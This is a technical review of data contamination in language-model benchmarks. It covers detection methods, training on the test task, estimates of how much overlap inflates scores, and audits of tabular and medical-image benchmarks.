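| Membership inference | The model's output exactly matches an answer in the dataset | Exposure to classification tasks, where a correct label could be a guess |
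| Comparing release dates | Better results on datasets older than the model's training data | Whether exposure caused the difference |

Li and Flanigan expect the release-date comparison to catch most contamination but also to produce false alarms. They expect few false alarms from the other methods, but those methods can miss a lot of contamination.

**Release dates.** For each model, they compared datasets released before its training data was complete with those released afterwards. They counted how often the model beat the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the dataset's most common label. There were 136 combinations of model and dataset for the older datasets and 56 for the newer ones.

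Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without examples in the prompt. Li and Flanigan found only one statistically significant improvement over the baseline in cases where they considered contamination impossible. The model davinci-001 achieved it on a set of news sentences labelled by sentiment.

Newer datasets might be harder. To reduce this risk, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as GSM-8K. They also checked that the accuracy of fine-tuned models on the remaining datasets did not correlate with release year (R² = 0.001). But the newer datasets could still be harder for zero-shot models. Several have unusual subjects, such as legal wills and central bank statements, and a zero-shot model has to work out what the labels mean from the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn this from the training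 set.

The comparison is also less informative than it seems because the open models' average performance was close to the majority baseline even on the pre-2021 datasets. A model that barely beats the baseline on old datasets would probably fail to beat it on new ones even if it had never trained on either.

The evidence is stronger for the GPT-3 series. From davinci-001 to davinci-002, performance rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. A general improvement in following instructions should have raised both.

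A release date doesn't always separate seen from unseen data. Some GPT-3 models did well on FOMC, a dataset of central bank statements, although it was officially released after their training data ended. The dataset's creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before the release, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used the data from those tests to update its models.

**Training data.** Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on small public datasets, so Li and Flanigan could search these for examples of each task and check the matches by hand. They then compared each model's performance with LLaMA's. Four of the 16 classification datasets had no distinctive wording to search for. Averaging the published changes for the other twelve gives:

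| Model | Datasets with matching examples | Average change | Datasets with no matches | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2 | +10.9% | 10 | +0.7% |
| Vicuna | 4 | +5.7% | 8 | −6.0% |

Vicuna's training data had 33 matches for RTE, and its performance on RTE rose by 10.6 per cent. Alpaca's had only eight for SST-2, where its performance rose by 14.6 per cent. This suggests that a few dozen examples among thousands can affect performance. But Alpaca's largest gain, 24.2 per cent, was on a dataset with no matches, and Vicuna's performance fell by 23.2 per cent on another. Because the results vary so much, averages over two or four datasets are weak evidence. RTE and WNLI have the same number of matches in Vicuna's data, probably because both are inference tasks and the search counted the same examples twice.

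Li and Flanigan tried to extract training examples for each task by asking each model to write them. They didn't require an exact match with the dataset, because training on any examples of a task would count as contamination. In their results table, davinci-001 could do this for three of the 16 datasets, davinci-002 for seven, and davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo for 13. Vicuna could do it for four and Alpaca for none. The other models had no instruction tuning and couldn't follow the request, so their failure doesn't show whether they had seen such examples.

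Accepting examples that aren't in the dataset makes this test less reliable. For instance, davinci-003 produced examples for NewsMet, a dataset about metaphors in the news, although NewsMet came out in 2023 and the model's training data ended in June 2021. NewsMet's creators may have tried the dataset on OpenAI's models before releasing it, as FOMC's creators did. Or the model may have had enough general knowledge to invent suitable examples, in which case its success on older datasets doesn't prove it had seen them either.

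**Membership inference** means working out whether particular data was in a model's training set. Li and Flanigan gave the models questions from Spider without the names of the database's tables and columns, then counted how many of the resulting queries exactly matched the dataset's. They argue that a model can only produce those names if it was trained on the data. But some names are easy to guess. If the question is how many singers there are, a model might well use "singer" as the table name.

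Newer models produced more exact matches. The number of matches also correlated strongly with accuracy on Spider when the prompt did include the names. Li and Flanigan give the correlation as R = 0.88 in the text, but their chart's caption gives R² = 0.88, which would make R about 0.94. Either way, a model that is better at writing database queries would tend to do better on both measures. No model matched more than a few dozen queries in a development set of about 1,000, so remembering those queries can't explain most of the improvement in accuracy. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from contamination.

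Together, the four methods indicate that some of these models had very likely trained on some of the tasks, but they don't provide corrected scores.

### Practising the task without seeing the test

A model can also improve on a benchmark by training on other data for the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". It includes adding instruction data to pretraining, rewriting web text as questions and answers, and choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. They don't consider it malpractice, as they do training on the test data, but they show that it can make comparisons between models misleading.

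They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM-8K. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted this equation:

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r* + ε

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computation used to pretrain it, *c* is the point where models start to do better than chance, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random error. θ is the average accuracy gap between newer and older models pretrained with the same amount of computation.

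Newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM-8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM-8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gaps almost disappeared. They later applied the same fine-tuned models to other benchmarks:

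| Benchmark | Size of gap before fine-tuning | Size of gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM-8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 1.6 | 1.3 |

After fine-tuning, only the gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH were still statistically significant. They had shrunk by 33 and 19 per cent respectively, though the paper's text swaps the two percentages. Some of the remaining difference may be due to a mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the test. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points before fine-tuning to 1.6 after, and was no longer significant.

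Two further experiments make it less likely that memorised test questions caused the original gaps. The first changed only the format of a test. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a cloze format, in which the model isn't shown a list of options and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In this format, newer and older models differed by about a point or less. Listing the options, as MMLU normally does, produced the gaps of 11 to 12 points in the table. Putting MMLU in the cloze format reduced its gap to 0.8 points. If the newer models had simply memorised the answers, they should have kept more of their lead in the cloze format.

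In the other experiment, they fine-tuned some of the older models on the task data and compared them with the same models without fine-tuning. This created gaps of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM-8K, similar to those between newer and older models. Fine-tuning both groups on the task data then reduced the gaps to 0.6 points.

This correction can change which model someone chooses. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally for the same amount of computation. Models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 16.

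Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues lacked access to most of the training data, so they inferred what the newer models had trained on from dates and scores and could not establish exactly what it was. Their correction also depends on the extra fine-tuning being enough that further practice would make no difference. It requires a lot of computation, and took about 10,000 hours of processing on H100 chips.

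The correction is good for comparing base models, but it has a more basic drawback for a cross-task collection because it can't restore a few-shot test. Once a model has been fine-tuned on 100,000 multiple-choice questions, multiple choice is no longer an unseen task for it.

CrossFit's main comparison is less vulnerable to earlier exposure because it uses the same base model with and without upstream training, so any exposure affects both scores. Exposure would probably make upstream training look less useful, since a model that already does well on a task has less to gain.

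*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar effect in models trained for reasoning. Fine-tuned models outperformed their base models by an average of 27 per cent, but the gap nearly vanished after reinforcement learning at test time, which was meant to make all the models equally familiar with the task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's output, kept a consistent advantage, so task familiarity doesn't explain every improvement.

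### Is broad task training a fault?

Many developers would say that training on lots of tasks is how one builds a general model. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, but users want it to answer questions and follow instructions. It would be strange not to train it in these skills just to keep a benchmark uncontaminated. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely agree, and add that nobody can reliably detect or prevent such training. They compare it to training at high altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

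*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats deliberately training on a benchmark's own datasets as manipulation. This doesn't contradict the case for broad training, since practising multiple-choice questions in general is different from training on the benchmark being reported. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because many instruction collections include the training sets of well-known benchmarks. A developer who only wants a helpful model may therefore train on them too.

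As with other kinds of overlap, whether the training is a problem depends mainly on what is claimed about the model. If the model was already trained on inference, that undermines a claim that it learned inference from five examples, but not a claim that it is good at inference.

### The CONDA database

Evidence of exposure is scattered across papers and technical reports. To collect it, the organisers of CONDA, a 2024 workshop on data contamination, set up a public database and invited researchers to submit cases. As of 23 June 2024, it had 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 91 evaluation datasets and 42 models or training corpora (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024, *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*). Each entry gives an estimate, from the contributor or an earlier paper, of the percentage of a dataset's training, development or test set that appears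 in a model's training data or in a corpus.

Sainz and colleagues count 432 cases of contamination, of which 317 involve test sets, 95 development sets and 20 training sets. They also count 144 cases where a check found no contamination. The total is 576, ten more than the number of entries they state, and they don't explain the difference.

Exposure to a task's training examples is enough to invalidate a few-shot claim, but the database includes few training sets, and most contributors had looked for test examples. The database is therefore a much better guide to test data contamination than to task contamination.

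It also shows that CrossFit's switch to T5-v1.1 avoided the labelled tasks that Raffel and colleagues had added on purpose, but not the task data already on the web. C4, that model's only training data, has 35 reports involving test sets, more than any other corpus. The affected datasets include GLUE, SuperGLUE, RACE, SICK, PAWS and many others that CrossFit uses, as well as SNLI and SciTail, which FLEX uses for testing.

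These reports don't show how much the exposure helped. Sainz and colleagues count anything above 0 per cent as contamination, so one leaked example and a fully leaked test set each count as one case. A match may also involve only the input, since a web page can contain an SNLI sentence without its label. Sainz and colleagues warn that the entries are hardly comparable because they come from different detection methods.

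The counts by model partly reflect where people looked. GPT-3 has the most reports, with 24, but OpenAI had published its own analysis of overlap, which gave contributors something to submit. BART, CrossFit's main model, doesn't appear in the counts. That could mean its training data is clean or nobody submitted a check.

### What outsiders can check in 2025 and 2026

The separation between pretraining and task training has become less clear since CrossFit. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo as models whose developers put instruction data into pretraining. The label "base model" therefore no longer implies that a model has learned only from ordinary text. A benchmark builder who wants a model that hasn't been trained on labelled tasks has to read how its developers made it.

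Fully open models are the easiest to check. Spiesberger and colleagues could find copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data because anyone can search it. Outsiders can't search the training data of most other models. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most language models have no public statistics on overlap between their training and test data, and that outsiders can't measure it without access to the training data.

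Without access to the training data, outsiders have to rely on membership inference. Some methods prompt the model to reproduce a dataset word for word, while others analyse the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. Sainz and colleagues point out that companies offering a model only through an online interface may not provide the information some methods need. Even correctly detecting that a model has seen a dataset doesn't necessarily mean its score is inflated, as Dubey found with Mistral 7B.

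Some developers publish detailed checks of the data they add. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares the full text of all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can find copied or reworded problems in the new training data, but it can't show what the base model had learned earlier. It also isn't designed to measure how much practice the new tasks give the model in the type of work being tested.

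### What "few-shot" can still mean

Li and Flanigan define an evaluation as few-shot if the model has seen only a handful of examples of the task. Under this definition, few developers could show that a current general-purpose model's result on a well-known public dataset is few-shot. The term is still useful if it describes the test rather than the model's whole history. "Five-shot" then means that the prompt, or the final round of fine-tuning, contained five labelled examples. This tells users how many examples they would need to supply to get a similar result.

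A few-shot test can also measure how much the examples help. In FLEX, they raised the average accuracy of the model without upstream training by 12.8 points. This improvement is real whatever T5 had trained on, but the model may have learned the task from the examples or used them to identify a task it had already learned. After upstream training, the same examples added only 6.9 points, so a small gain can mean that the model already did well without them.

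To show that a model can learn a new task from a few examples, a researcher needs a task that the model couldn't have been trained on. Using a new or restricted dataset doesn't guarantee this. Hugging Face chose GPQA and MuSR for its 2024 leaderboard partly because it considered them free from contamination, since access to GPQA is restricted and MuSR was new. Newer models still had a small lead over older ones on both, which disappeared when every model had been trained on multiple-choice questions.

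A better test would use a rule that didn't exist when the model was trained, such as a company's new scheme for sorting customer complaints. The model will almost certainly have sorted other texts into categories before, so a good score would show that it can learn a new rule from a few examples, but not that it learned how to classify text from those examples.

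## Estimating how much overlap changed a score

Most researchers have to test models on public datasets that may overlap with the training data, and then estimate how much the overlap changed the scores. The amount of overlap is a poor predictor of that change. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) found that up to about half of the questions in COPA and SIQA, two commonsense benchmarks, shared text with the models' training data, with no measurable effect on the scores. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, they estimated that overlap had added 18 points to the score of the largest model they studied.

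### A worked example

Suppose 30 per cent of a test's questions also appear in a model's training data. The model gets 80 per cent of these right and 50 per cent of the others, so its overall score is 59 per cent. The 30-point gap between the two groups may be due partly to exposure and partly to the overlapping questions being easier, as with the repeated questions that Lewis and colleagues studied.

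A comparison model that hasn't trained on the overlapping questions can help to separate the two explanations:

| | Overlapping questions (30%) | Other questions (70%) | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed model | 80 | 50 | 30 | 59 |
| Comparison model | 60 | 45 | 15 | 49.5 |

The comparison model also scores 15 points higher on the overlapping questions, which exposure can't explain. If those questions are easier by the same amount for the exposed model, difficulty accounts for 15 points of its 30-point gap, leaving an excess of 15. Only 30 per cent of the questions overlap, so the excess adds 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points to the total score. Without exposure, the model would have scored about 54.5.

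In general, let *q* be the share of questions that overlap, *a*₁ and *a*₀ the exposed model's scores on the overlapping and other questions, and *b*₁ and *b*₀ the comparison model's scores. Then:

effect on the total = *q* × [(*a*₁ − *a*₀) − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)]

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It depends on four assumptions:

- The comparison model had no exposure. If it had some, the estimate will usually be too low.
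- Without exposure, both models would have had the same gap in points.
- Exposure didn't change the exposed model's score on the other questions.
- The search sorted the questions correctly.

The second assumption is the hardest to defend, especially if one model is much stronger than the other. If the exposed model had scored 90 on the other questions, its predicted score without exposure would be 105 on the overlapping ones, which is impossible. The comparison model should therefore be about as capable as the exposed one, and ideally a version of the same model.

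The estimate also needs a large test set. If the two models' errors are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 4.5 ± 2.7 points with 1,000 questions and about 4.5 ± 8.4 points with 100. The second interval is too wide to show whether exposure helped.

Other adjustments give very different results from the same figures. One reports only the score on the clean subset, the questions without overlap. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) proposes another, the "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked example as wrong but keeps it in the total number of examples.

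| Adjustment | Adjusted total | Assumed score on the overlapping questions without exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 80 |
| Comparison model | 54.5 | 65 |
| Clean subset | 50 | 50 |
| Anti-Hack score | 35 | 0 |

The Anti-Hack score is best treated as a lower limit, since a model would normally have got some of the leaked questions right anyway.

### Comparing the full test with a clean subset

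Developers of large models have mostly used clean subsets, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020 and Google did for PaLM in 2022. They removed the test examples that shared too many runs of words with the training data, then compared the score on the remaining examples with the score on the full test. Singh and colleagues call the full score minus the clean score the estimated performance gain. In the worked example, it would be 59 − 50 = 9 points, twice the estimate from the comparison model.

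Developers often concluded from such comparisons that overlap had little effect. Singh and colleagues calculated gains for GPT-3 ranging from about 7 points on its most affected benchmarks to −9.8 on another. The negative figure may mean that the clean questions on that benchmark were easier, or that too few remained to give a reliable score. Either is more plausible than exposure to test questions lowering the score that much. If differences in difficulty can produce an apparent loss this large, they can also hide a real gain.

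Missed matches are another problem because they leave exposed questions in the clean subset, which raises its score. If the search in the worked example found only half of the overlapping questions, the "clean" score would be 55.3 instead of 50, and the estimated gain would fall from 9 points to 3.7. Random false alarms don't shift the average this way, but they leave fewer clean questions, which makes the result less certain.

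Singh and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated the effect of overlap for such reasons. They tested four ways of measuring it on 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models. For each combination of model and benchmark, they tried different thresholds for calling an example contaminated, and chose the one with the highest value of:

*z* = estimated gain / (σ / √*N*)

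Here σ is the standard deviation of scores on the full benchmark and *N* is the number of clean examples. The best measure overall was the share of an example's tokens in its longest match. With this measure, 54 of the 91 combinations showed a significant gain, compared with 33 to 37 for each of the other three measures, which add up all of an example's matches. An example that contains several unrelated stock phrases can look contaminated when its matches are added up.

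They also found that requiring long matches misses a lot of overlap. With runs of ten tokens, 33.8 per cent of the examples in PIQA, a benchmark on everyday physical knowledge, overlapped with Llama 1's training data. With runs of eight tokens, 67.9 per cent did, and the additional examples contributed to the estimated gain. *HRM-Text* (2026) still describes a version of the test with longer runs, of 13 and 20 tokens, and reports no significant effect for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

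For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. These figures are probably too high. Choosing the threshold with the strongest result favours large estimates, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that such a search could favour measures that flag easy examples. Big Bench Hard also combines many tasks, so the flagged examples may come mainly from the easier ones. Anyone applying this method to a cross-task collection would have the same problem, and should calculate the gain separately for each task before averaging.

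### Comparing two models on the same questions

A different approach is to keep the questions fixed and change the training data. In *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) did this with UnifiedQA's training mixture to find out whether an improvement from adding new training datasets came from memorised answers.

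Hartill and colleagues trained one version of BART on the original mixture, and another on the same mixture plus two synthetic datasets that teach simple numerical reasoning. They trained each version three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. One of the added datasets pairs short passages with questions, such as which of two American football teams had the lowest number of field goal yards. The other has symbolic expressions, with tasks such as finding which of two made-up words comes with the smaller number. Other researchers had designed both datasets to improve performance on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions often require counting or comparing quantities.

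They then selected test questions that the models were unlikely to have memorised:

1. Compute embeddings for the question (with its passage) and the answer in every test and training example.
2. Score each pair of test and training examples by the average cosine similarity of their questions and answers, multiplied by 100.
3. Keep the test questions whose closest training example scores below 60.
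4. Of these, remove any whose answer shares a word with that closest training example.

In symbols, with *q* and *a* for the question and answer embeddings of test example *i* and training example *j*:

similarity(*i*, *j*) = 100 × [cos(*q_i*, *q_j*) + cos(*a_i*, *a_j*)] / 2

They chose the threshold of 60 by reading the ten most similar pairs in each dataset at several values until they found one at which no pair looked memorisable. For example, a DROP question about the second most common kind of household and a SQuAD question about the "second highest demographic for households" had a similarity score of 94.4, and both had the answer "non-families".

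Hartill and colleagues found two other problems while preparing the test sets. DROP's development set had more than 800 exact duplicates, which they removed. These questions were repeated within the test data, not shared with the training data, but the repeats would have given some questions extra weight. Questions with numeric answers were also much more likely to fail the similarity check, because small numbers such as 1 and 2 are common answers in training. To avoid this bias, the researchers removed all questions with numeric answers from DROP and its altered version, DROP-CS.

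The table gives scores without and with the two numeracy datasets. "Unmemorisable" is Hartill and colleagues' label for the questions that passed all the checks:

| Test dataset | Questions | All questions | Unmemorisable questions | Unmemorisable scores | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 3,277 | 40.2 → 46.5 | 652 | 41.7 → 45.5 | +9.0% |
| DROP-CS | 478 | 32.0 → 38.2 | 110 | 38.5 → 42.2 | +9.6% |
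| ROPES | 1,688 | 41.2 → 51.9 | 197 | 41.9 → 52.6 | +25.7% |
| NewsQA | 4,341 | 57.3 → 56.6 | 759 | 53.4 → 51.4 | −3.7% |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 63.5 → 62.3 | 588 | 60.3 → 60.4 | +0.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 55.6 → 55.4 | 129 | 60.7 → 61.0 | +0.4% |
| QASC | 926 | 37.7 → 36.2 | 99 | 36.4 → 33.7 | −7.4% |

Among the unmemorisable questions, only the improvements on DROP (3.8 points) and ROPES (10.7 points) were statistically significant. The change on DROP-CS was about as large as the one on DROP, but 110 questions were too few for it to be statistically significant.

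Both models started from the same pretrained BART and answered the same questions, so neither what BART learned in pretraining nor a difference in difficulty between subsets can explain these gains. The method therefore doesn't need access to the pretraining data.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how much memorisation could have contributed to the gains. On ROPES, the gain was 10.7 points for both the full set and the unmemorisable questions, so there is no sign that memorisation contributed. On DROP, the gain was 6.3 points for the full set and 3.8 for the unmemorisable questions, a difference of 2.5 points. Memorised answers could explain this difference, but numeracy training could also have helped more on questions that resemble the training data.

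One of the added datasets was built to use vocabulary and reasoning similar to DROP's, so a lack of memorised answers doesn't show that DROP was a new task for the model. Results on ROPES are better evidence of transfer, because its questions are about cause and effect in everyday and scientific situations and the numeracy datasets weren't designed for it. Hartill and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons such as "lower" and "less" helped on ROPES, but their experiment can't show whether this was the cause.

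DROP is meant to test numerical reasoning, but with the numeric answers removed, the experiment also can't show whether the model improved at producing numbers. The selected questions are only a fifth of those that remained, and some could still resemble training examples in ways the embeddings missed. The experiment measures the effect of adding two datasets, not how much of UnifiedQA's original performance came from overlap in the eight datasets it started with.

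### Removing the overlap and retraining

A developer can measure the effect of overlap by removing it from the training data and training the model again. This is the most direct test, but it is expensive, and it works only if nothing else about the training changes.

*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (Ichinose, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDIT, a method for generating training responses. The researchers took 250,333 instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had language models write the responses. The instructions included exact copies of 23.7 per cent of the prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0, one of their test benchmarks, but only 0.2 per cent of those in another, WildBench. Both benchmarks use a language model to judge responses instead of matching them to a fixed answer, but a model that had trained on a prompt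 could still benefit by learning a good response to it.

They removed training instructions that closely matched a test prompt, then retrained Llama 3.1 8B on 80,000 examples from each filtered dataset. They did the same for other public datasets:

| Training data | Examples before filtering | AlpacaEval win rate, before → after | WildBench score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDIT, responses from Gemma 3 | 250,333 | 72.9 → 69.6 | 54.1 → 52.1 |
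| CoDIT, responses from Qwen3 8B | 250,333 | 55.3 → 53.5 | 48.3 → 46.8 |
| LMSYS, ordinary responses from Gemma 2 | 453,861 | 31.9 → 30.1 | 36.2 → 33.8 |
| Magpie-Pro | 299,912 | 31.6 → 32.2 | 26.9 → 26.5 |
| WebR-Pro | 87,498 | 34.5 → 35.9 | 37.2 → 39.4 |

The CoDIT datasets still produced the best models by a large margin. With Gemma 3 responses, the lead over WebR-Pro on AlpacaEval fell from 38.4 points to 33.7. So the overlap the filter removed can't explain most of CoDIT's advantage.

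The loss of other training data, rather than overlap, probably explains part of the 3.3-point fall in the first row. The training set shrank by two-thirds, and scores also fell on WildBench, where there was hardly any overlap to remove. Training on 80,000 randomly chosen examples without filtering would have helped separate the two effects. For a cross-task collection, the equivalent is to remove the overlapping examples in one run and the same number of unrelated examples of the same task type in another, then compare the two models.

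### Adding test questions on purpose

Researchers can also add test questions to clean training data. They then know exactly how often the model saw each question, and can compare that model with one that saw none. Several recent experiments have used this design to study the effects of repetition, model size and later training.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B from scratch, inserting benchmark questions with their correct answers at random points in 210 billion tokens of text. Questions that appeared four times gave the model an advantage of about one percentage point, and those that appeared 144 times gave it an advantage of 19 points.

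Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, whose 5,000 problems require written solutions. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to accuracy, but at around 100 copies the models began to reproduce the solutions nearly perfectly. That is a very large amount of overlap, since 100 copies make up about 2 per cent of the biggest model's training data.

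When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to practically zero, the same as without exposure, so the models hadn't learned to solve them. But Yang and colleagues found that training Llama 2 13B on rephrased questions greatly improved its score on the originals. Llama 2 13B was far larger than Schaeffer and colleagues' models and already had some ability in the subject, so the failure of very small models on reworded questions doesn't show that training on paraphrases is harmless.

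Larger models usually gain more from the same exposure to test data. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that the benefit grows with the number of parameters when the amount of training text is fixed. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, training on copies of the test set also improved larger models' predictions of its solutions proportionally more than smaller models'.

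In Singh and colleagues' estimates, larger models appeared to gain more from overlap on about half of the combinations of benchmark and model family, but the larger Llama models gained less on benchmarks such as TriviaQA and HellaSwag. The researchers suggest that these models already did well on the clean questions and had less room to improve.

Models gradually forget test questions as they train on other text. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that the effect of exposure to test questions shrinks as the amount of training text grows. When text and parameters grow together, though, a single exposure can still raise a score by up to three points. The paper also uses these experiments to estimate that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the beginning of its training, but it extrapolates this from how training changes a model's weights and does not test what that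 model remembers.

When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, models with fewer than ten copies of the test set in pretraining got better at predicting the test solutions, while models with more copies got worse. The heavily exposed models seem to have improved at new problems but forgotten the solutions they had memorised, and for such small models the forgetting had the larger effect.

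A model has less time to forget benchmark data it sees near the end of training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on three copies of six benchmarks along with 10,000 other examples. The model averaged 53.3, compared with 42.5 for a version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. But a third version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2, so ordinary training can raise scores more than leaked tests do. *Gaperon* (2025) also reports that adding benchmark data late in pretraining produced smaller gains than expected, with diminishing returns as the share of that data increased.

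In CrossFit and similar collections, upstream training comes just before the few-shot stage, so an overlapping example in the upstream data will probably affect the score more than one the base model saw early in pretraining.

### Stock prices and tabular data

Two recent audits of other kinds of data show how a comparison model can help and what can go wrong without a suitable one. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) studied Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on about four million tables. The model's developers had tested whether it could predict a missing value in new tables from a few examples.

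Tabula-8B scored 99.6 per cent on a dataset about women's employment, and Gorla and Puduppully found all 753 of its rows, with the correct answers, in the model's training data. They also describe a case that no search for matching rows could find. The task was to predict the day of the week of exercise sessions from details including the date. None of the sessions were found in the training data, but 844 records in unrelated tables gave one of the test dates with the correct day, so the model could have memorised that answer without seeing the dataset.

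To estimate the effect of such exposure, they fine-tuned the same base model on general instructions with no tables. For tasks that ask which quarter of a dataset's range of values a number belongs to, they also gave it 10,000 examples in that format from 20 other datasets. The comparison model therefore knew the format but hadn't trained on the large collection of tables. These are the average scores on the remaining 26 datasets, in points above the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer:

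| Datasets | Number | Tabula-8B | Comparison model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices and other financial data | 12 | 66.1 | 48.2 | 17.9 |
| Other subjects | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 | −0.1 |
| All | 26 | 34.0 | 25.8 | 8.2 |

The calculation from the worked example applies here, with datasets in place of questions. Tabula-8B's excess on the financial datasets is 17.9 − (−0.1) = 18 points. Because 12 of the 26 datasets are financial, this excess adds about 8.3 points to its average, which is its whole lead. Comparing Tabula-8B's own scores on the financial and other datasets would have given a gap of almost 60 points. Most of that gap is unrelated to exposure, because the financial tasks are easy for both models. The input often includes an adjusted closing price nearly identical to the closing price they have to predict.

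The comparison is unusually good because the two models share a base model, but whether a dataset is financial is only a rough guide to whether it was exposed. Gorla and Puduppully confirmed copied records in several financial datasets and treated the rest as high-risk because such data is so common online. Tabula-8B had also trained on many other financial tables, so some of its advantage could come from practice with that kind of data.

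Their evidence is weaker for a dataset on Pokémon characters. They searched the training data for the 98 test examples that the comparison model got wrong, and found all of them with the right answers. They didn't report the same search for the examples that model got right. If those were all in the training data too, being in the training data wouldn't explain why Tabula-8B did better on the 98.

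### Duplicate brain scans

In the tabular audit, exposure appeared to explain a model's entire lead. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite with brain scans. In the most widely used public dataset for classifying brain tumours, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8 per cent) had a near-identical copy in the training set. The researchers trained nine kinds of image model on the official training set and tested each with and without those images.

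Removing the duplicates raised balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, by an average of 0.9 points. The best model's score stayed at 95.0 per cent. Vangala and colleagues suggest that the duplicates may have been harder than the other images, that the models didn't train long enough to memorise individual scans, or that the task was so easy that memorising them made no difference.

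The benchmark had other problems besides the duplicates. Among the 201 test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to their original source, 95.5 per cent came from a patient who also had other scans in the training set. The images without tumours also came from a different source than most of the images with tumours. A simple classifier that used only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, could separate the two groups with 95.9 per cent balanced accuracy. The image models didn't have access to these properties, but they could have used visible traces of the source, such as differences in brightness or framing.

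Removing duplicates fixes neither of these problems, the two that matter most, so a stable score shows only that the duplicates had little net effect. Something similar could happen in a text collection if an auditor removed copied questions but left other questions on the same passages, as with Quoref's question-writing and question-answering tasks.

Vangala and colleagues also tried to test whether the duplicates were easier than the other images, using two comparison models that hadn't trained on the dataset. The model specialised in biomedical images did 3.5 points better on the duplicates, and the general-purpose model did 10.1 points worse. For a model that scored the same on both groups, comparison with the biomedical model would imply that exposure had lowered its total by about 1.0 point, while comparison with the general-purpose model would imply that exposure had raised it by about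 2.9. Vangala and colleagues rejected the method for this dataset. Using at least two comparison models is a good way to test the assumption that differences in difficulty affect all models alike.

### When overlap lowers a score

Overlap can lower a score if a test input looks like a training input but has a different answer. In WNLI, for example, a model may repeat the label it learned for a similar sentence pair.

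Overlap between datasets can also lower a score. Hartill and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they removed near-duplicate examples from the training portion of Musique, a dataset of questions that require several facts. BART then did better on test questions that shared words with the duplicates but had different answers. It had apparently learned from the duplicates to associate certain words with the wrong answer.

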